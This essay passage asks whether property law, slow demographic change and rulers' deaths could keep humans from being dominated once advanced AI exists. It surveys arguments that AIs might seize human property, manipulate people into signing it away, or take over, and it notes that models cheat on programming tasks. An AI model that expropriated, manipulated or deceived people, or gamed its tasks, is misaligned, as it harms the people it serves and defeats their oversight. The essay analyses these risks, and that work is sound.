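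The model suggests another way property rights might limit domination. Nobody in the model owns the prize until somebody wins it. If the law protected part of everyone's income, the prize would be smaller and people would have less reason to seek power. With two players and the same costs as before, neither would start to arm if the law protected at least three-quarters of what they could otherwise fight over. But somebody would have to enforce that law, and Papazyan points out that anyone who intervenes in the contest becomes part of it.

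## Whether property rights would hold under advanced AI, and whom they would protect

Once AI can fight and keep records, most enforcers of property law may be machines. People who can no longer earn wages or win a war would then live on what they own, and it is unclear whether they would keep it. It is also unclear whether secure property rights would protect people in general, because many people own almost nothing and the same rights would protect the largest fortunes.

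### Humans as pensioners

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people could live among much more capable machines the way pensioners live among the young. Pensioners do no paid work, and a few fit young people could overpower most of them, yet the young seldom take their savings. In *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares choosing what robots to build with choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree would look for cheap goods, familiar company and a low risk of robbery rather than study surveys of the inhabitants' values. When Hanson asked his students what robots they would like, most seemed to want them weak, stupid and easily killed. He would rather have capable robots that live under the same law as people.

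Robots would need some law to settle their own disputes. If that law also protected human owners, robbing a human would weaken rules that every robot relied on. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson suggests that even modest savings today could support many descendants if property stayed secure. At an annual return of 5 per cent, $10,000 grows to about $1.3 million in a century.

In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson complains that many people still think only sympathy stops the young from killing pensioners and taking their things. But pensioners have other protections that humans might lack among machines. They can vote, and their children are among the workers. Nearly all workers also expect to grow old, so robbing pensioners would weaken a rule they will need themselves, whereas no robot expects to become human. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) called Hanson's argument "much weaker than it looks".

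### Why robbing one group might frighten the rest

Katja Grace, in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, explains how the protection could work without sympathy. It seems at first that a powerful AI should rob a human whenever the property is worth more than the cost of taking it plus whatever the human would have produced. Grace replies:

1. This calculation imagines one strong AI and one weak human. If there are many strong agents, a robber also has to worry about the others.
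2. Law is in effect a promise by a very large group to take the victim's side.
3. Anyone who wants to break the promise must recruit a majority of the powerful, and each one he approaches may report him.
4. If he succeeds, his allies belong to a smaller group that has just shown it can rob a minority. Any of them might be in the next one.

Steps 3 and 4 resemble Weingast's game, in which one group helps another to avoid facing the ruler alone later. These steps might work among AIs that cared nothing for people.

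A rough calculation shows how afraid the AIs would have to be. Suppose that humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and that AIs own the rest and could seize the human share at no cost, dividing it in proportion to what each already has. If the AIs discount future income at a rate *r* a year, the seizure pays unless it raises each AI's own yearly risk of losing everything by more than

*r h / (1 − h)*

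With a discount rate *r* of 5 per cent, the AIs would tolerate an extra risk of about 0.6 per cent a year if humans owned a tenth of everything, 5 per cent if humans owned half, and 45 per cent if humans owned nine-tenths. More patient AIs would tolerate less risk. With *r* at 1 per cent, each figure would be a fifth as large.

Owners' fear that their own property will be taken next protects small human holdings much better than large ones. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, because humans would own nearly everything at first.

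### Giving AIs something to lose

The calculation also assumes that the AIs own something. AI systems currently cannot own property, make contracts or sue, and *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that this could be dangerous. Salib and Goldstein think humans and capable AIs would face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side did, each would do best by permanently disempowering or destroying it, even though both would prefer peace. They propose giving AIs the basic private-law rights that companies have.

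To see how rights might help, suppose that peace is worth 5 to each side and open conflict 2, while a surprise attack is worth 7 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises the value of peace to 10, attacking a peaceful partner becomes worse than keeping the peace. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, because it gets 2 instead of 0, so trade makes peace stable only if each side trusts the other to keep it.

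Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Guive Assadi points out in *The case for AI property rights* that Salib and Goldstein assume AIs will want to buy human labour. He thinks that if AIs owned property too, the fear of setting a precedent for seizing it could deter them from taking people's property, even if people lived entirely off investments.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because seizing Alaskans' property would destroy trust in property rights everywhere. This is plausible, but Alaska is an easy case for his argument. It has less than 1 per cent of the country's wealth, so by the formula above, taking it would not be worth an extra risk of even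 one in 2,000 a year. Americans elsewhere also have friends and relatives there.

Assadi's evidence for the harm done by insecure property comes from Russia between 1918 and 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops, the economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. But because the Bolsheviks threatened almost every owner, their failure is weak evidence of what would happen if a ruler robbed one group and reassured everybody else.

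He also expects property rights to make AIs safer by giving companies a stronger reason to build AIs that want to repay them, since an AI entitled to its own wages could choose whether to repay the company that trained it. But companies would first have to accept a law that let their AIs keep what they earn.

Assadi concedes that none of this would restrain a single AI that was stronger than everyone else combined, since it would have no reason to worry about frightening the others. He puts the chance of the sudden, software-driven acceleration that might produce such an AI at 5 to 10 per cent. That looks low given the work of Chan and colleagues, whose central estimates of the returns to AI research all imply acceleration, though they list several things that could prevent it.

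### The city that belongs to mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask readers to imagine a city where mice legally own most of the property. The mice make decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody could predict when or how this arrangement would end, but that the mice would be left with little or no real power.

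They also doubt that AIs would see robbing humans as a precedent for robbing one another. When a farmer takes eggs from his hens, his neighbours do not conclude that he will steal from them. AIs might check one another's honesty by inspecting each other's internal workings, or jointly build an AI to enforce their agreements. Humans could not judge such arrangements well enough to join them safely.

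Unlike humans, the mice have never owned anything and could not sign a contract or complain when someone broke it. Humans wrote the existing laws, hold the existing titles and could tell an AI exactly what it had promised. Babies may be a closer comparison. A baby who inherits a house cannot defend it, but adults manage it as trustees and courts punish trustees who steal. However, trustees and judges were once babies and often have babies of their own, and an AI may not have similar reasons to protect humans.

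People sometimes enforce property arrangements for the benefit of animals, but within limits. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog, which a judge cut to $2 million.

### The argument about galaxies

By January 2026, several writers were discussing how AI shares might turn into ownership of moons and galaxies. Simon Lermen criticized the idea in *On owning galaxies*, describing property rights as entries in government databases that matter only while enough force backs them. The Aztecs, for example, were rich but lost their gold to the Spanish, who were stronger.

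Lermen adds that force might be unnecessary, because a much cleverer AI could get people to sign away their property by legally valid means. Something similar has happened between humans. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the United States divided tribal land into private plots, and by 1934 Native Americans' holdings had fallen from 138 million acres to 48 million. The government sold land it called surplus, and many individual owners sold their plots or lost them to unpaid taxes.

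Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about such scenarios, replied that property might survive because companies already train their models on written specifications, which tell them, among other things, to serve users well and not to break the law. He agreed that people would get nothing if AI turned out to have goals its makers did not intend. But if the training continued to work as the models improved, they would preserve the existing order because their instructions would still tell them to follow the law, and nobody would have had time to replace that order. A chief executive who wanted to rewrite the specification for his own benefit would need many employees to keep quiet, and OpenAI's safety staff have repeatedly quit and founded competitors.

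Others in the discussion objected that models still cheated on programming tasks despite their specifications. One pointed out that a whole company might put itself ahead of everyone else even if its chief executive could not act alone.

Hanson hoped that AIs, whatever else they wanted, would respect human property to protect their own. Alexander's defence of property instead requires developers to make AI reliably law-abiding, and whoever controls the specification to leave other people's property alone. If both conditions held, people would be safe even from AIs that had no reason to fear that taking human property would set a precedent for taking theirs.

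### Robbing one group and sparing the others

If developers fail, human owners must rely on the kind of protection Hanson describes, which depends on whether AIs could exclude humans from property law without making their own claims less secure. Groups of people have excluded others in this way many times in history.

By the 1820s the Cherokee had farms, treaties with the United States, a newspaper and a written constitution. Georgia nevertheless gave their land to white settlers by lottery in 1832. The Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but in 1838 soldiers still drove out some 16,000 people, thousands of whom died. Assadi argues that the removal was a mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse. He may be right about the wars, but the settlers' own titles stayed secure, and investors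 kept putting money into American land.

In England, Henry VIII closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540 and took their estates. He paid most of the former monks a pension and sold most of the estates to nobles, gentry and merchants. The new owners' titles soon became so secure that his daughter Mary could not make them give the land back when she restored Catholicism in the 1550s.

Idi Amin's expulsion of Uganda's Asians fits Assadi's argument better. In 1972 Amin gave them 90 days to leave, and about 50,000 did. He handed many of their shops and factories to soldiers and supporters, and much of the country's trade and industry collapsed. Much of this damage occurred because Uganda lost the people who had been running the businesses. AIs would not face that problem if they seized the property of humans whose work they no longer needed.

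Assadi thinks the clearest case in which total expropriation was profitable was nineteenth-century Tasmania, where British settlers killed or removed nearly all the Aboriginal people. He attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any authority with which the British could negotiate. He infers that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a separate and much stronger society of AIs, and safer if many kinds of AI joined human institutions gradually. The Cherokee, however, had spent decades adopting their neighbours' institutions, but they remained identifiable as a separate group and were forced off their land.

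Grace also worries about the visible line between the groups. If everyone can see which group will be robbed, members of the other group have little reason to fear that they are next. A reader of *Retiring Humans* told Hanson that AIs could hardly ask for a clearer line than the one between machines and humans. Grace therefore hopes for a great variety of robots and of mixtures of robot and human, and she thinks giving the two groups separate laws would be a terrible mistake. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson also wants both groups to use the same institutions. Assadi adds that AIs without rights would share a grievance, and he cites slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

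If humans and AIs held shares in the same companies, it might be harder for AIs to take human property without hurting other AIs, but perhaps only slightly. Burning down a factory would hurt its AI shareholders too, but an AI could avoid this by striking the human names off the share register. Western governments similarly singled out one owner in 2022, when they froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves without touching anyone else's. Most other countries went on holding dollars and euros.

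Human owners can therefore take only moderate comfort from history. Fear of a precedent protects owners when other people think they could be next, but it has often failed when the victims seemed different from them.

### Keeping the estate and losing the position

People might also keep everything they own and still lose their power. Beren Millidge compares humans with Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled the government when the Industrial Revolution began. Industry needed huge investments, so the aristocrats seemed well placed to own it too. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force in most industrial countries, often without a political revolution.

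He gives several reasons. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and landowners knew less about them than industrialists did. Aristocrats could not buy a share in every promising business, because many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits. Managers also knew far more about a company than its investors did and could often do as they liked.

Small losses in each round of growth can add up to a large fall in the original owners' share of wealth. If they capture 99 per cent of new wealth in each round and newcomers get the rest, the owners' share tends to fall by about 1 per cent a round once new wealth far exceeds the old, and halves in 69 rounds. If they capture 90 per cent, it halves in seven. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Millidge expects the newcomers this time to be AIs that can trade on their own account. He adds that human owners might become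 much richer than they are now while their share of the total shrank towards zero.

The aristocrats' story is partly reassuring, since the Grosvenor family no longer controls Chester's seats in Parliament but still owns much of Mayfair and is among the richest in Britain. However, the Grosvenors lost their power to other people, in a country whose laws continued to protect them as citizens. Human minority shareholders in an economy of AIs would depend on the AIs both to pay their dividends and to uphold the laws that protect them.

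### When secure property concentrates power

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that advanced AI might freeze the distribution of wealth. In his simple model, people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls the resources controls what they produce. If everyone invested everything, someone who owned 1 per cent of the world would keep 1 per cent for ever. If some people spent while others saved, the savers would gradually acquire nearly everything.

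This has not happened, Christiano says, mainly because the most important resource is people, and nobody can own the next generation. Machine labour would change each of the things that have worn fortunes down:

| What has eroded the influence of wealth | What machine labour might change |
|---|---|
| Most income goes to workers, so 1 per cent of capital earns about 0.3 per cent of world output | Capital buys the workers too, so it earns about 1 per cent |
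| Governments tax fortunes and redistribute them | AIs that share the owner's aims may gain political representation and oppose this |
| Owners die and leave their money to managers and heirs with other aims | An AI manager can have exactly the owner's aims |
| Each generation forms its own values | Owners can choose the values of new machines |

The 0.3 per cent figure explains less than it seems to. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the economy grows at 3 per cent, a family that reinvested everything would multiply its share of the world's capital almost sevenfold in a century, even though workers received most of the income. Families rarely reinvested everything, because they spent some of the money and lost some to taxes, wars and heirs who managed it badly. These were probably the more important limits on old fortunes.

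The economist Thomas Piketty made this gap between returns and growth famous in 2013, when he argued that fortunes tend to grow without limit unless wars or strong redistribution interrupt them. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this has not been true so far but probably will be. Until now, they say, saving by the rich has partly offset its own effect on inequality. As capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise, because a worker who already has two hammers gains little from a third. Once robots can use the hammers, the return need not fall in this way.

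Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose capital starts with 30 per cent of income. In a standard model, if capital per worker grows by a factor *k*, the ratio of capital's income to labour's becomes

*(3/7) × k^((σ − 1)/σ)*

Capital's share of income then depends mostly on whether σ is above or below 1:

| Growth in capital per worker | Capital's share if σ = 0.5 | Capital's share if σ = 2 |
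|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 30% | 30% |
| 10 times | 4% | 58% |
| 100 times | 0.4% | 81% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies that found capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect AI to change that eventually. In late 2026, American employees still received about half of national income.

If nearly all income came from capital, it would go to the owners of capital. The richest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Many people's main asset is a house, which Trammell and Patel expect to gain little from automation. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income, now 0.42 in the United States before redistribution, could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

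In practice the rich save more, and they can invest in private companies closed to small investors. Such companies held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 per cent now. Small differences in saving and investment would matter a great deal in a fast-growing economy. Suppose capital returns 20 per cent a year, and a group that owns a tenth of it saves 90 per cent of its income while everyone else saves 70 per cent. The group would own 38 per cent of all capital after 50 years and 78 per cent after a century.

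Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved most. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is combining underused workers with imported machines and know-how.

### Assumptions behind the spiral

Millidge disagrees with Trammell and Patel about who would own the successful new businesses. New companies have regularly made outsiders rich, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". In Millidge's account, the newcomers keep what they earn. The law could settle the matter either way, which creates a problem for Assadi's proposal to let AIs own property. Owning property might give AIs a reason to spare human owners, but it would also let them grow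 richer than those owners.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection in *Dos Capital*. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but says they assume that humans will remain the main owners, make sensible decisions among more capable minds, and have their claims respected at any scale. If AIs may own capital, he expects them to end up with all of it. He also asks why anyone with a long life and plenty of money should mind that somebody else owns a galaxy, and answers that sufficient wealth soon becomes power. Inequality alone is not domination, but it becomes domination when an owner can use wealth to control the law and so interfere with whomever he likes.

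Brian Albrecht makes a narrower criticism in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). He argues that labour's share of income can fall to zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task or capital keeps growing faster than labour for ever. Capital will keep growing that way only if the return on new capital always exceeds its loss in value plus the return people need to persuade them to save. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, the return must stay above 33 per cent however much capital already exists. Albrecht thinks capital's share could well stop at 60 or 80 per cent.

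His hurdle may be too high. Hardware loses value quickly because the same money keeps buying better hardware, which also makes it cheaper to expand. But the difference between 80 and 100 per cent would matter for domination, because workers who still produced a fifth of income could strike, and they would lose that power if their labour were worth nothing.

Trammell and Patel's remedy is a steep tax on capital, heaviest on the largest fortunes, and high taxes on big inheritances. Albrecht replies that savers may save less. If they insist on a 5 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax means investments must earn 10 per cent before tax, so people build fewer machines and wages fall. Lower wages do serious harm while most people live on them, but matter less once people live mainly on transfers, which the tax could fund.

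A flat tax on spending, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. Trammell and Patel accept this in a later addition to their essay, but point out that ownership would still become more concentrated. People might then live well on payments from a state that depended on a few owners for its revenue.

### What antitrust can and cannot disperse

Goldstein and Salib think that markets and democratic governments would break up early concentrations of wealth, as they did after industrialisation. Trade tends to move resources to whoever can use them best. An owner who hoards a resource to get a better price encourages others to invent substitutes, and he has no monopoly on new ways to use it. Governments can also break up companies with too much market power. Goldstein and Salib trust these forces enough to accept a rule that whoever first reaches resources in space may keep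 them.

Standard Oil shows both the strength and the limits of the argument. The company refined about 90 per cent of American oil at its peak. By 1911, when the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies, new competitors had already cut its share to about two-thirds. But John D. Rockefeller received shares in all the new companies and became richer as those shares rose in value. Competition and antitrust law reduced his control of the market, but his fortune was dispersed mostly through gifts, inheritance and later taxes.

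Antitrust law therefore does not address the spiral Trammell and Patel describe, which could happen even in perfectly competitive markets. A family that owned a thousandth of every company in the world would have no monopoly to break up, but it could still pull further ahead in wealth each year. Goldstein and Salib's answer to this problem depends on redistribution, which they think voters would demand. They argue that if one private company owned all the AI labour, it would be politically easy for a democracy to regulate it heavily, or to expropriate it and share the proceeds.

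On this view, most people are safe because the majority can override the property rights of the very rich. That would require a state strong enough to take vast fortunes but restrained enough to leave small ones alone. People with small fortunes would also need some reason to trust that restraint.

The tax would also have to be hard to avoid. Trammell and Patel point out that investors can avoid a tax by putting new money in another country. If capital starts out evenly split between two countries, the low-tax one will have twice as much as the other after about a decade at returns of 5 per cent, but within a year at returns of 100 per cent. A tax haven that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too rich and well armed for other countries to punish. They therefore think the tax would need strong international coordination, which they admit full automation would make harder to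 achieve.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a worse case that he considers unlikely but possible. Governments exempt their AI companies from ordinary rules because they fear foreign rivals, and the companies take over energy, logistics and much else. The companies become partners of the security services and can punish a country or a competitor by cutting off its access to AI. Carvalho still considers competition policy a critical tool, but a government would have to use it before coming to depend on the companies. When the Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, the judges, clerks and marshals who dealt with the company did not work for it. A government that ran its courts and tax offices on one company's AI would need another supplier, or a system of its own, before it could safely order that company to break up.

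## Slow population change and the death of rulers

Property laws protect a minority only while the people who make and enforce them choose to. If another group grew from a small minority into most of a country's voters or soldiers, it could rewrite those laws. But births and deaths usually change the relative sizes of groups so slowly that the others have decades to respond. Death also removes every ruler, usually within a few decades of taking power.

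### How long it takes to outnumber everyone else

Let *p* be a group's population share, meaning its fraction of all the people in a society. Its odds, *p/(1 − p)*, are the number of members for each person outside the group. If the group starts with a share *p₀* and its growth rate is higher than everyone else's by *g*, then after *t* years

*p/(1 − p) = [p₀/(1 − p₀)] × e^(gt)*

A group that starts at 1 per cent of the population must grow 99-fold relative to the rest to reach half. This takes about 460 years if it grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest, and 153 years if it grows three points faster. A group that starts at 10 per cent would take 220 years at one point and 73 years at three.

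A growth advantage of three percentage points a year is close to the most that large families have achieved. The Hutterites, a Protestant group who farm communally in the United States and Canada, grew from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, or a little over 4 per cent a year, with hardly any converts. Married women who lived through their childbearing years had more than ten children on average. Their birth rate has since fallen a great deal. The Amish grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, but they are still only 0.12 per cent of Americans. If they kept outgrowing other Americans by three points a year, they would become a majority in about 224 years.

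Migration can work much faster. Mexico began letting American settlers into Texas in the 1820s and in 1830 tried to stop more from coming. By the mid-1830s the settlers outnumbered the Mexicans there several times over, and in 1836 they won independence.

A small group can also dominate a large one without outgrowing it. Around 1900, fewer than 200,000 British people ruled almost 300 million Indians. Slow population change therefore limits only power that comes from population size.

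### Why slow change helps bargains last

People who expect a rival to outgrow them might attack while they are still stronger. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war is destructive, there is normally some peaceful division that both sides would prefer to fighting. But the rising side faces a commitment problem, since it can promise generous terms today and then demand better ones once it has grown. Fearon points out that the declining side may therefore fight now to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear a future attack.

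Suppose two groups share an income of 1 a year, and each values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's. All their income from now on is worth 10. A war would destroy 20 per cent of that income and permanently give the rest, worth 8, to the winner. A group with a 60 per cent chance of winning can therefore expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from fighting now.

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole income of 1. From next year on, the rival can push it down to whatever a war would be worth to it by then:

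| Its chance of winning next year | Value of a war next year | Same, valued today | Value of peace | Its best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 59% | 4.72 | 4.25 | 5.25 | Keep the peace |
| 30% | 2.40 | 2.16 | 3.16 | Fight now |

On these numbers, the group fights if it expects its chance to fall below about 53 per cent. The threshold depends on who makes the offers in bargaining. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) lets the declining side make them, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by not fighting. Peace is then worth 4.96 to the group even if its chance will fall to 30 per cent, and that value is just enough to prevent a war. Powell shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by avoiding war. He finds the same mechanism in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why elites extended the vote.

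If the fall from 60 to 30 per cent took thirty years instead of one, the group in the example would never have a reason to fight, because each year its rival could give it enough to make up for the next small loss.

However, Krainin (2015) finds that slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive wars, sometimes after a delay. Much depends on how patient people are. If both groups value next year's income at 0.99 times this year's, then under Fearon's assumptions a group with a 60 per cent chance of winning will fight if it expects that chance to fall by more than about 0.66 percentage points a year.

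Population change can be compared with this limit if a group's chance of winning equals its share of the population. A group with 60 per cent of the population loses 0.24 percentage points of its share a year to a rival whose annual growth rate is one point higher, and 0.72 points if the rival's rate is three points higher. Ordinary differences in birth rates would therefore not cause a war even between very patient groups, although a rival that grew as fast as the Amish might. A sudden fall in the group's chance of winning from 60 to 30 per cent would need a faster change than births can produce, such as a plague, a new weapon or perhaps AI workers that their owner can copy.

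Germany's fear of Russia before 1914 fits this account fairly well. Russia had more than twice as many people and a higher birth rate, but it had outgrown Germany for years without provoking a war. German generals were alarmed instead by a programme of railway building and army expansion that they expected to make Russia too strong by about 1917. Historians still disagree about how much this fear contributed to the war.

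### Fixed shares in Lebanon and Northern Ireland

Lebanon last held a census in 1932, under French rule, and officials counted slightly more Christians than Muslims and Druze combined. When the country became independent in 1943, its leaders agreed that the president would be a Maronite Christian and the prime minister a Sunni Muslim. Christians received six seats in parliament for every five that went to Muslims and Druze.

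Muslims then had more children than Christians, and more Christians emigrated. The exact shift is unknown because no government has dared to hold another census. A common estimate is that Christians fell from 51 per cent of the population in 1932 to 40 per cent in 1975, which would mean that the Muslim population grew only about one percentage point a year faster than the Christian one. Muslim leaders asked for a larger share of power, and most Christian leaders refused. A civil war began in 1975, lasted fifteen years and killed well over 100,000 people.

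In Fearon's model, such a slow shift did not have to lead to war, because the Christians could have conceded a few seats every decade. But the agreement had no way to adjust the shares, so any concession called the whole agreement into question. Without a census, the two sides could not agree on how large a concession should be.

Lebanon's military balance had also changed much faster than its population. Thousands of Palestinian fighters moved there after Jordan drove them out in 1970 and 1971, and many Lebanese Muslims saw them as allies. Syria and Israel later sent in their own armies. Population change gave the Lebanese something to fight about, but the arrival of the fighters probably better explains why the war began when it did. The peace agreement of 1989 gave Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats in parliament, and this split is again fixed however the population changes.

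Slow population change can also prolong domination. When Britain divided Ireland in the early 1920s, about two-thirds of the people in the new Northern Ireland were Protestants. Their Unionist Party governed without a break until 1972, and many local councils favoured Protestants for jobs and houses. Catholics could not hope to outvote Protestants for generations. The 2021 census was the first in which people from Catholic backgrounds outnumbered those from Protestant ones, by 45.7 to 43.5 per cent.

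### The Americas after 1492

Estimates of how many people lived in the Americas in 1492 range from under 10 million to over 100 million, with many recent ones around 50 or 60 million. By 1600 the population had fallen by perhaps nine-tenths. European diseases such as smallpox and measles caused much of the decline, but the order of events differed from place to place.

On the island of Hispaniola, domination came before the fall in population. From the 1490s, Spaniards forced the Taíno people to mine gold and grow food for the colonists. Probably at least 100,000 Taíno lived there when Columbus arrived, and a Spanish count in 1514 found about 26,000. The first recorded smallpox epidemic did not reach the island until 1518. Other diseases may have arrived earlier, but violence, forced labour and hunger must have caused many of the deaths.

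Disease helped the Spanish conquer Mexico. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac, who had ruled for less than three months. Hernán Cortés took the city the next year with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies. Two of the worst epidemics, in 1545 and 1576, struck people whom Spain already ruled.

Disease probably also killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac in the 1520s, and two of his sons went to war over the throne. Francisco Pizarro and his 168 men captured the winner, Atahualpa, in 1532. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell cite this war as an example of how a disputed succession can hasten the collapse of an empire.

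Population change mattered more in North America. The settler population of what became the United States, including enslaved Africans, grew from about 250,000 in 1700 to 5.3 million in 1800, or 3 per cent a year. If the Native population shrank by 1 per cent a year over the same period, the two growth rates differed by four percentage points, enough to raise the settlers' share of the total population from a tenth to nine-tenths in 110 years. As the settlers multiplied, they took more land, and the Native people they drove out died in greater numbers from hunger, war and disease.

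Population change led to domination in some parts of the Americas and resulted from it in others, and often each made the other worse. The relative sizes of groups change slowly only if nobody can kill, expel or bring in people on a large scale. Slow population change therefore gives little protection against a conqueror who can already do these things.

### Falling birth rates

The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women were having about 2.3 children on average, down from about 5 in the 1960s. It expected the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s. But birth rates have fallen much further in some places than in others. Africa's share of the world's population rose from about 9 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2024, and the UN projects that it will reach about 26 per cent by 2050. Europe's share fell from 22 to 9 per cent between 1950 and 2024.

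These changes have been large but slow. Since 1950, Africa's population has grown an average of only 1.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's. Africa is also divided into more than fifty countries, which do not act together.

Very low birth rates may eventually make the relative sizes of countries' populations change faster. In South Korea, women had about 0.75 children each in 2024. If that continued, each generation would be little more than a third as large as the one before, and the population would eventually shrink by about 3 per cent a year. A neighbour whose population stayed constant would then gain on South Korea about as quickly as the Amish have gained on other Americans.

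A country's number of young people falls long before its total population does. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to 450,000, largely because there were fewer young men to conscript. A country's share of its region's soldiers can therefore fall noticeably within a decade. Its rivals would expect this, since everyone who will turn 18 in the next 18 years has already been born.

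### What changes when a ruler dies

A ruler's death can interrupt even a successful conquest. Mongol armies had just overrun Hungary when the Great Khan Ögedei died in December 1241, and they withdrew within months. Some historians think their commanders wanted a say in choosing the next ruler, while others blame a shortage of pasture and the strength of Hungary's stone castles. The death of the Great Khan Möngke in 1259 is a clearer case. Two of his brothers fought over the succession, and the empire broke into four parts that never again acted as a single state.

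One leader's effect is hard to measure because leaders often lose power when things are already going badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoid this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They compare economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

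Economic growth changed more than usual after autocrats died, sometimes rising and sometimes falling. Jones and Olken estimate that an autocrat one standard deviation better than average raised growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. They found no effect after the deaths of democratic leaders, though with only 22 such deaths they could have missed a small effect. They also found no effect in autocracies that had political parties. A ruler's death therefore seems to matter most where the ruler alone decided policy.

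This evidence is about how well rulers govern, not whether their subjects became freer, because a dictator's successor can govern better and still be a dictator. A slaveholder's death in the American South did not usually free anyone, and his heirs often sold enslaved people to pay his debts, separating many families.

### Who comes next

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) describes a dilemma for ageing rulers. If a ruler names no successor, his supporters may start plotting early, because they cannot be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after he dies. If he does name one, that person gains by getting rid of him.

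The economist Gordon Tullock suggested that letting the eldest son inherit, known as primogeniture, eases both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and the heir is young enough to wait. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800:

| Who inherited | Monarchs | Share deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years |
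| Winner of an election, usually among nobles | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years |
| Ruler's brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years |

Part of the difference in reign length comes from age, since monarchs took the throne at an average of 26 under primogeniture and 35 where brothers inherited. Stable countries may also have found it easier to adopt primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell compared monarchs of the same country under different succession rules. They still found that primogeniture made rulers safer.

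Primogeniture also made rulers' subjects safer in one respect. Opalo, in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, quotes a later paper by Kokkonen and Sundell, which found that monarchs' natural deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war and that primogeniture reduced this danger. Hobbes had already argued that without a right of succession, which he called an "artificial eternity", people would return to war whenever their ruler died.

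The advantage of primogeniture depended on what a country needed from its ruler. *Storm from the Steppes* (Smith 2025) examines more than 300 dynasties across Europe and Asia. Rulers reigned for about 15 years on average where sons normally succeeded their fathers, and about 6 years elsewhere. But dynasties with father-to-son succession lasted mainly in places safe from the cavalry armies of Inner Asia. Where those armies fought, a state needed an adult who could lead troops and hold a coalition together, even if choosing one meant a violent struggle.

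Successions also gave people a chance to win concessions if they already had some power to resist their ruler. *Autocratic Succession and Urban Regime Change* covers 293 cities between the Netherlands and Switzerland from 1000 to 1400 and finds that they were more likely to gain self-government after their lord died. When Duke Henry III of Brabant died in 1261, his cities formed a league within months, and his successor sought their consent for all important decisions. The effect was stronger in cities with walls, which a new lord would have struggled to retake, and there was no effect where the lord had an administrator living in the city.

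### Dynasties and parties that outlived their founders

Modern dictators' deaths seldom bring down their governments. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, the regime survived through the following year in 87 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent when dictators left in other ways. Coups occurred in 6 per cent of the years when a dictator died in office, compared with 32 per cent after other exits, according to the political science site Good Authority.

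The comparison understates how much a dictator's death threatens the regime. Dictators who die in office have avoided being overthrown, often for decades, so their regimes were probably stronger to begin with. The other ways of leaving office include coups and foreign invasions, which often aim to replace the whole regime. Even so, 87 per cent is high enough to show that regimes usually survive a dictator's death in office. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), a researcher puts the figure at about 80 per cent even for dictatorships built around one person.

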